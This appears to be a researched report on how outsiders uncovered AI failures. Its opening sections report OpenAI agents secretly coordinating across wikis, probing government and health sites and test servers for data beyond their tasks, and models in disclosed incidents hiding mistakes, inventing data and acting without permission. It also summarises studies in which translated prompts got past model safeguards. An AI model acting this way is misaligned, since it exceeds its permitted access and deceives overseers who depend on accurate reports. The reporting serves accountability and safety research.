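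OpenAI also said that it could not respond meaningfully to the report because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. This is a fair complaint, since a developer with advance notice can correct mistakes. However, by 3 September OpenAI had analysed enough of the material to dispute Olejnik's description of it.

OpenAI issued a fuller statement on 5 September, part of which Engadget reproduced in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it considered the wiki incident an instance of "misalignment", the industry's word for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, and similar to cases it had already shared. It pointed to three earlier documents that described agents using the internet in unintended ways. OpenAI did not tell Reuters what it had known or why it had waited, according to the news agency's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'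 and need for more transparency* (2026).

A general description of such behaviour did not help the people whose websites the agents had filled. DseWiki's operator spent hours clearing up. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides the hosting and software for DseWiki and five other affected wikis. Satter and Seetharaman reported on 9 September that Leitner first heard from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters took its new findings to the company. He said the unsigned email he received fell "considerably short" of what he had expected. OpenAI could have written to him in June without waiting for an industry standard.

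### Volunteers extend the search

The same day, Willison turned the researchers' data into a searchable database, and readers on LessWrong pointed to further wikis and to a link-shortening service at Vanderbilt University. One of those readers opened a Discord server for the investigation, apparently the one that became Swarmchasers. The Nightingale researchers soon added ten more sites to their report, Axios noted. By early October, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal had profiled the volunteers.

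Reuters reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups for its article of 9 September. Many had searched for data strings that appeared on both the German wiki and other sites at about the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for the same odd questions, such as ones about cancer in Iowa. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found traces on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 that nobody had previously disclosed, and Von Arx's group had 23.

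Reuters could not verify every claim. All the investigators it spoke to agreed that the number was above ten, but their counts were not fully independent because many of them started from the same DseWiki data. A hoax is unlikely where a site's own records date the posts to May, June or July, because nobody could have copied strings from the researchers' data before it was public.

Most of the sites were obscure, such as two Polish technology workers' personal pages, wikis about brain-teasing games and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that agents made close to 30 edits on the high-school chemistry wiki and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on Iowa cancer statistics. DeGraff also linked the agents to unauthorised queries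 of an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers added that this data was public and that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database.

The evidence linking OpenAI to these sites was much weaker than it was for DseWiki, although some of the activity led back to Microsoft Azure. The University of Toronto, whose link shortener was on several lists, said that OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity". Vanderbilt and several other site owners did not reply to Reuters. OpenAI would not discuss the number of sites, but said that a wider review had so far found nothing to match the Hugging Face attack in scale or severity. Slade Byrd told Nolan that the new finds pointed to activity both before and after the period in the original report.

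### A 48-hour search of public records

At the end of September, nine investigators at the security firm Asymmetric Security spent a weekend testing what a larger team could find with the same kind of evidence. They examined reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) used only public data, including web archives and the posts preserved on collusion.wiki.

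The team found that agents had tested the defences of a wider range of websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. The agents had reached test versions of several sites, including one belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Some of these returned data, all of it public as far as the team knew. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research tasks, such as looking up prescription statistics, and tried other routes when they could not get the figures.

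Majid and colleagues saw agents trying to obtain non-public files from a climate website and extra records from a US Department of Education database, which the research group Transluce had already reported. They found no evidence that either attempt worked. But some of the agents' methods left records that had been erased or that the team could not access, and the team concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data. Only OpenAI or the owners of the affected systems could check. The investigators' firm sells investigations of this kind, so it had a commercial reason to publish quickly, but it linked to many of the records it relied on.

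### OpenAI's later disclosures

OpenAI promised on 5 September to publish a framework for reporting misalignment, and on 16 September it released six cases. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes models in training or evaluation that, among other things, tried to hide mistakes, made up data or acted without permission. In one case an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", a phrase from the headline of Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

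The framework also covers unapproved coordination between AI systems, which is what happened on DseWiki. OpenAI also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). If it works, it should help when some employees know about a failure and the people handling alerts do not.

In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported another four, which involved financial, medical and government data. By then the total was 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical", yet took months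 to discover or disclose them. Altman may still be right that they were less severe than the earlier ones, since those included the Hugging Face attack, but the "critical" rating means they were not minor.

The wiki report probably hastened these disclosures. On 31 August OpenAI was still declining to describe its agents' activities in May and June, but within three weeks it was publishing cases under a new policy. Congressional pressure after the Hugging Face incident may also have contributed. Outsiders could hardly have found many of the cases, because a model that invents data during an internal test leaves no trace on a public website. For the same reason, they cannot check whether the list of 19 cases is complete.

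### How governments responded

On 9 September Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote to Altman and set a deadline of 24 September for a reply, though a letter from a single senator cannot compel one. He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts over several weeks, which other sites its agents had used, when the company had learned of them and why it had not disclosed them. He also argued that the case showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which one of his bills would require.

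Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from New York, said that after the Hugging Face attack he and Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. He promised hearings if his party won the House in November. Nolan (2026) explained in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that US law did not require OpenAI to report the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing transparency laws would not cover such events and that Congress or the states should extend them.

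European rules are stricter. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, Nolan wrote, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI may have informed the regulator without telling the public, or it may have filed the report only after the story broke.

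OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* countered that the company had signed one, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But The Next Web conceded that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits none of these categories cleanly, and that reports under the code go to officials rather than the public. OpenAI was right to the extent that the rules had a gap, but the gap did not stop it from disclosing the incident voluntarily.

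The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The wikis' owners may have little chance of redress. One commenter on LessWrong argued that American law defines hacking as an intentional act, and that it would be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI had intended what happened. European law may differ. Leitner would not tell Reuters whether he had contacted the authorities.

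### Did finding it require German?

On the available evidence, the wiki's being German had very little to do with its discovery. The agents' messages that Reuters and Willison quoted are in English, as are the names of the pages the agents created, and the tasks concerned mostly American and Australian statistics. The researchers started from a question in English about types of software, and the answer led them to the wiki. They did not search in German or start from any knowledge of German websites. The same approach led others to a chemistry wiki in Massachusetts and personal pages in Poland.

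The researchers thanked Andy Haupt "for translation and advice" but did not specify what he had translated. It was most likely the wiki's own pages and its human users' contributions. Knowing German would have made it easier to understand what the site was for, who ran it and how its moderators had reacted, but would not have helped much with the server logs and timestamps that tied the posts to OpenAI.

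Knowing the site well was not enough to identify the agents either. The moderator who cleaned up on 2 June presumably read German and knew what normally appeared on the wiki, and noticed the intruders almost three months before the researchers did. But anyone who found links and English notes about American statistics all over an old wiki could reasonably take them for spam. The researchers knew about the Hugging Face attack and were looking for agents, so they recognized the pages as the work of agents.

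## Which AI failures were found by people who spoke the language?

In three cases, outsiders found an AI failure because they could read Burmese, Chinese or German. In another, when the Nightingale researchers found OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, knowing German hardly mattered. A speaker may read what a system produces, know what a phrase means locally, and know where to look for trouble. Machine translation has since taken over much of the reading, but it replaces local knowledge less well.

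### Hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar

By April 2018, some 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had fled a military crackdown in Myanmar, and a UN investigator had said people were using Facebook to incite violence against them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told US senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers to review posts. That August, Reuters and the Human Rights Center at Berkeley looked at what was still online.

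Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) documented more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, almost all in Burmese. Some had been on the site for as long as six years. The posts called Muslims dogs and maggots and urged people to shoot them. Facebook's rules banned dehumanising attacks on ethnic groups, so anyone who could read the posts could see that they broke the rules.

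Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. English speakers in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, and one recalled that they would just say they didn't know the language. By June 2018, a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar, but the number of users there had grown to 18 million.

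Software did not make up for the shortage. Facebook acknowledged that its systems struggled with Burmese script because of the way computers often display the fonts. Its automatic translation was also poor. In an August 2017 post, a user urged others to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) in Myanmar. Facebook translated this into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistranslation doesn't explain why the post stayed up. But an English speaker who checked the post with Facebook's translation tool would have seen nothing wrong with it.

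The collection doesn't show how common such posts were, since the team was looking for hateful material and Facebook published no data to compare it with. Facebook already knew about the general problem. Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, had raised it with a vice president in November 2013, and David Madden, an entrepreneur in Yangon, had presented examples at the company's headquarters in 2015. Facebook had failed to detect many of the posts and to take years of warnings seriously enough.

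Some of the mistakes had little to do with language. Activists once reported a photograph of an aid worker, posted with a comment that called him a traitor to the nation. Facebook rejected the report. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the activists had reported the photograph but not the comment above it.

Facebook removed the posts that Reuters showed it and agreed that all of them broke its rules. It admitted that it had been "too slow to respond" to concerns from Myanmar and said it had banned a number of hate figures and organisations (Reuters, *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*, 2018). Earlier that year, Zuckerberg had credited the company's systems with detecting a wave of inflammatory messages. Six Myanmar groups wrote to him, "We believe your system, in this case, was us", and he apologised.

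### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters or words. Developers usually build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, counts which neighbouring pairs occur most often in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", which then merges with "e" to form "the". A long phrase can become a single token only if it appears extremely often.

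In May 2024, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the researcher Tianle Cai listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in the model's public vocabulary. According to MIT Technology Review, only three were common enough for everyday conversation, and the rest came from gambling or pornography. The longest was an advertisement for free Japanese pornographic videos. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

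OpenAI almost certainly employed people who could read Chinese, and any of them could have spotted the problem within minutes by sorting the list by length. Cai's advantage was thinking to look. It isn't known whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the phrases and considered them harmless.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the problem more carefully in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. Six experts, with doctorates in subjects from Chinese linguistics to computer science, labelled the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary that were longer than two characters. Fluency was not always enough, and they needed a search engine to establish that one token, which means "green grass", is also the name of well-known pornographic software.

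The experts counted 773 polluted tokens, including 459 about gambling and 219 with sexual content. Most of the others were less troubling, such as "watch online". The paper is inconsistent about their share. Its results section gives 46.6 per cent, which implies a total of about 1,660 long Chinese tokens, but its introduction puts the total above 3,500. According to the abstract, pornography and gambling make up more than 23 per cent, so the count is safer to use than either percentage. By the same definition, the older GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had 17.

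Such phrases can enter the training text even through respectable websites. In mC4, a public collection of web pages, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news site with mostly normal articles but spam at the top and bottom of the page. One gambling phrase appeared there 67 times.

GPT-4o could explain 88 per cent of ordinary Chinese tokens but only 44 per cent of the polluted ones. When asked to repeat a polluted token, it did so correctly about half the time. Few users will ask a chatbot to explain a gambling slogan, so the direct harm is probably small. The tokens are more interesting as evidence about the training data, which OpenAI keeps secret.

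Byte-pair encoding adds common combinations first, so a token's position in the vocabulary indicates roughly how often it occurred. Zhang and colleagues used public text collections to fit the relation *F* = e^*a* × *i*^*b*, where *F* is a token's frequency, *i* is its position, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. From the position of one token, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5 per cent of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new vocabulary, her name was at position 181,497, close to its 185,946 in GPT-4o's.

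This is a clever check, but only OpenAI could confirm the estimate. The estimate also depends on the assumption that OpenAI built the vocabulary from the same kind of text it used to train the model. On mC4, the method estimated that 3.13 per cent of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14 per cent.

A more striking claim in the paper, that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite "hello", looks like a mistake. The two tokens are close together in the vocabulary, so the formula gives them nearly the same frequency. The 2.6 figure probably comes from measuring text by volume, since her name has five characters and the greeting has two.

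OpenAI kept the vocabulary. In August 2025, more than a year after Cai published his list, GPT-5 was still using it.

### Microsoft's chatbot and three elections

Microsoft's Bing Chat, since renamed Copilot, answered questions by searching the web and summarising the results. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested it before the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse in October 2023.

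For AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023), political scientists and local journalists suggested questions voters might ask. Native speakers who knew the local context translated the final list from English. The team wrote 3,515 prompts but could run only 867 of them, because Microsoft's defences against automated access kept interrupting the collection. Between 21 August and 2 October they gathered 5,759 answers, and thirteen people who knew the languages and the local politics coded 1,374 of them. They found factual errors in 31 per cent and judged 30 per cent accurate. In the remaining 39 per cent, Microsoft's chatbot avoided the question.

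The results differed by language. The last column below leaves out the evasive answers.

| Language of prompt | Answers coded | Accurate | Evasive | Wrong | Wrong when it did answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |

The chatbot seems to have made errors less often in French than in German, but only because it dodged more of the French questions. When it answered, it was wrong about twice as often in French or German as in English. Some of this gap may reflect the questions, since the mix differed between languages and the French questions covered only Switzerland. A single coder judged most answers, so there is no measure of how often two coders would have agreed.

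Many of the errors were in fluent, plausible German, and it took someone who followed local politics to notice them. The chatbot often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse, though he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. When asked for the candidates of the Swiss party SVP, it listed only those in Aargau, the first canton in the alphabet. It also said that the Bavarian party Freie Wähler had lost support after an antisemitism scandal about its leader, when the party had gained support. AlgorithmWatch noted that on 12 September the chatbot put the party at 4 per cent in the polls, when forecasts that day ranged from 12 to 17 per cent.

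Microsoft said it had corrected some of the answers and recommended a stricter setting called "Precise", although the chatbot's default remained "Balanced". The team then repeated the prompts it had shown Microsoft and added 14 the company had not seen. The poll figures had improved and the chatbot no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels, but it still made up scandals about Swiss politicians in two of three attempts. The report's summary says Microsoft was "unable or unwilling to fix the problem", which is harsher than this small retest supports. The company had fixed several of the examples it was given, but apparently not the underlying fault.

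The researchers also released the conversations as a public dataset, described in *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers*, so others can check the coding. AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots again before later German state elections. The testers had reached Google's Gemini model through an interface for programmers, and Google reasonably objected that the app most people use would have blocked the questions. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* included replies from Google and Microsoft, but OpenAI did not respond.

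### Are answers still worse outside English?

The largest recent test involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries. In May and June 2025 they put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Significant problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had significant problems with accuracy. Among the answers the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem was 37 per cent, down from 51 per cent in an earlier study.

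The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Their journalists also knew which assistant they were rating. But the published examples are specific enough to check. When asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini answered with a crude joke from a Radio France comedy segment as though it were news reporting. A Czech evaluator noticed that Copilot had presented a politician's praise of NATO as fact.

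The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. The EBU and BBC warn against reading this as a ranking of languages. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so chance alone could easily move a figure by nine percentage points in either direction. That doesn't explain the whole range, but some journalists may also have been stricter than others. The evidence that sourcing differed by language is firmer, because the team could count links automatically. Answers in English were more likely to include at least one source link. Georgia's public broadcaster complained that the assistants relied mostly on English-language summaries even when asked to use its own reporting.

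*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found little difference between languages in how often chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state. The institute, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18 per cent cited such sources. They appeared in 12 of the 60 answers each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for French and German, a difference too small to mean much. The wording of the questions mattered more than the language. The chatbots cited these sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

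For the analysts in ISD's audit, knowing Russian propaganda outlets mattered more than knowing Italian. ChatGPT cited an obscure Azerbaijani site in answer to German, Spanish and Italian prompts, and the analysts recognised the article as a repost from the Russian state broadcaster RT. Only two links led to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites whose influence on chatbots researchers dispute. ISD tested only widely spoken European languages, with questions translated from English, so its result is weak evidence about languages with less text online.

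The clearest gap in recent work is in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026. Each day's questions came from that day's articles on six BBC services, whose local journalists write their own stories. Accuracy was 79 per cent for Hindi and between 89 and 91 per cent for English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi.

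The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but their errors seem to have come from the search. For Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7 per cent, but the chatbots used English sources that gave 10 to 12 per cent. Such an answer counts as wrong because it differs from the article, although the English figure may be just as sound. Suzgun and colleagues found that part of the gap, but not most of it, arose because the BBC's Hindi service publishes more local and education news, which chatbots handle badly in every language.

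### How much weaker are safeguards in other languages?

A safeguard fails when a model gives help that its developer meant it to refuse. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training text. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the prompts got past a leading model's safeguards less than 1 per cent of the time before translation and 79 per cent of the time after it.

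More recent gaps are smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. It found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3 per cent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the English rate had been the same, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers to 75 prompts would have been less than one in a thousand. The ranking of the other five languages is much less certain, since each produced only five to eight unsafe answers. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from better safety training.

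Government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere found a modest gap too when they jointly tested two open models in ten languages, translating more than 6,000 prompts for the test (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of training text. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in a similar joint exercise with AI agents, English was only marginally ahead, with a pass rate of about 40 per cent. So a narrow gap between languages can also mean that the safeguards are weak in all of them.

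*IndicSafe* (2026) found a larger inconsistency when it tested models in 12 South Asian languages: safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8 per cent of prompts. This figure may overstate the problem. If it requires all 12 languages to agree, it would be about that low even if each language independently matched the expected judgement about 84 per cent of the time. Some models refused harmless requests in less common scripts, while others let unsafe material through.

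The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they cover only a few widely used ones.

### What machine translation and AI graders can replace

In the Hindi study, an AI model wrote questions in six languages and a program scored the answers, so a small team could run 12,600 tests in two weeks. On an additional day, Suzgun and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and had three AI models grade the free-text answers. All three graders agreed on 94.7 per cent of 850 answers. But they only had to check each answer against a known one, and their agreement doesn't show that a Hindi speaker would have agreed with them. When three models had to sort the chatbots' errors by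 cause, all three agreed only 54.5 per cent of the time. The claim that search failures cause most of the errors is therefore less certain than the accuracy gap.

Judging whether an answer is safe is harder still. In the government institutes' test, models answering in Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and some other languages opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, they tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would be impolite. A grader that looks for a warning or a flat "no" can misjudge both kinds of answer. Vij and colleagues concluded that an AI grader was a promising starting point but that people were still needed for mixed answers like these. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI grader and human experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu, so plenty of training text doesn't guarantee reliable grading.

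A translated prompt also keeps the assumptions of whoever wrote the original. As part of a collection of more than a million prompts in 44 languages, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared translated prompts with ones adapted to local circumstances. The adapted prompts exposed failures that the translations missed. In a Singapore government challenge, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, many of which would not have occurred to an English speaker writing a test.

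Software can learn some local meanings once people have explained them. After their experts labelled GPT-4o's tokens, Zhang and colleagues trained a Chinese model on the labels, gave it search results for each new phrase, and used it to check the vocabularies of other models. GPT-4o would have been a poor choice for this because it often could not understand the phrases.

AI can even suggest where to look. Kimi, for example, pointed the Nightingale researchers to old wikis, a type of website that exists in many countries. It is harder to see how a model would have identified the Burmese pages that were alarming people in Mandalay in 2014, when even Facebook depended on activists to point them out.

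It makes sense for a small group to have software sort through thousands of answers and ask speakers of the language to check only the doubtful ones. Some studies skip the speakers' check. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports its highest rate of unsafe answers, 24 per cent, for one set of Yoruba prompts. That figure is based on six answers that a program labelled unsafe. No Yoruba speaker has checked them, though one could read all six in a few minutes.

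## What have outsiders found by counting, tracing and obtaining records?

Some AI failures are obvious in any language but hard to measure. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted many sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X. Anyone who used X could see this happening, but they couldn't tell whether there were thousands of pictures or millions.

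### Counting the images made with Grok

Users on X could reply to somebody else's photograph and ask Grok's account for an altered version, which it then posted publicly. A one-click picture-editing feature became popular on 29 December, and two days later Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) compared the nine days before Musk's post with the nine days that began with it. The number of images rose from 311,762 to more than 4.4 million.

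The earliest counts came from individuals. Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analysed the images that the account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That comes to about 160,000 in a day. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour between them, TechSpot reported. Oh's figure covers only one day, so it can't show whether that day was typical.

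AI Forensics, which had also tested Microsoft's chatbot before the Swiss and German elections, took a sample instead. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 20,000 images that about 8,500 users had requested between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model labelled 53 per cent of them as showing people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions, though with so few images it could easily be out by ten percentage points. Bouchaud did not filter the images by content, but did not claim they were representative and sensibly did not estimate a total.

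*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made there in that period. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, and multiplying that share by the total gives the estimate.

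Because the sample was random and large, the sampling error is less than one percentage point. Mistakes by the AI tool matter more. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95 per cent for the tool, which combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised and the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. With that score, the true share of sexualised images would be about 59 per cent if all the tool's mistakes were false alarms, and about 72 per cent if all of them were misses. The total could then be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million.

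Conger and colleagues examined far more images, 525,000 from the first week of January. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, another classified those as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

| Count | Dates of the images examined | Images examined | What counted | Result | Estimated total |
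|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 5–6 January | 24 hours of posts | Suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour | None |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000, random | Sexualised photorealistic images of anyone, swimwear included | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |

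The two totals differ by 1.2 million, mostly because the teams counted different things. CCDH's period was two days longer, but that makes little difference, since applying its rate of 65 per cent to the newspaper's 4.4 million images would still give almost 2.9 million. Part of the gap arises because the newspaper left out men. In AI Forensics' sample, 81 per cent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, and if the same was true of CCDH's images, about 53 per cent of them were sexualised images of women. The rest of the gap probably comes from CCDH's broad definition, which covers any photorealistic person in swimwear, and from the newspaper's deliberate caution.

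The estimates are closer when converted to hourly averages. CCDH's is about 11,400 an hour and the newspaper's is about 8,300, compared with 6,700 on the one day Oh studied.

None of these totals measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it counted an invented woman in a bikini the same way as a real woman whose photograph someone had altered. Bouchaud's analysis of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok provides better evidence about consent. About 95 per cent were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image, and common words in those requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) later described all 50,000 posts as requests for images, which the original data do not support.

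The figures for children are less certain because they depend on few images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in a sample of 20,000, and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, and chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In a sample of the same size, Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing who looked 18 or younger. The difference may be because most of Bouchaud's sample came from before the surge, or because Gemini's age estimates determined which images a person checked.

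Vergnolle (2026) also misstates the estimate in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writing that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image also includes swimwear, so not every image would meet a legal definition of abuse material.

#### What xAI and regulators did

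According to heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*, posts from Grok's account had called the images isolated cases and said that xAI had fixed a failure in its safeguards. Oh's count made this explanation untenable. On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

By 9 January, xAI had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. People could still make images without a subscription in the standalone Grok app (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On 14 January, the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

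AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing fell from around half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January, so X could reduce the problem quickly once it tried. But on 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and some remained available at their direct addresses even after X had removed the posts.

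French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, before any of the counts appeared. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began an inquiry two days later. The European Commission, which had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, opened a formal case on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

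Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own case on 12 January, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom then ran its own tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a plan for Ofcom researchers to test both services in February and March from accounts Ofcom controlled. In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still made sexualised images when users wrote that the subject had not consented. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reports that a month earlier the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had also found Grok generating banned content.

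The European case was still undecided in early December, when a separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The company replied that people who tried to make sexual images of minors with Grok Imagine, its image generator, had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). That is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that simple, direct requests were enough on X.

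*Grok’d*, by the open-source investigation group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse in data from 7 January. It also found full or partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders. CIR argues that basic safeguards work, citing the far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image tool. However, abuse of those tools may be harder to see because neither posts its pictures to a social network by default.

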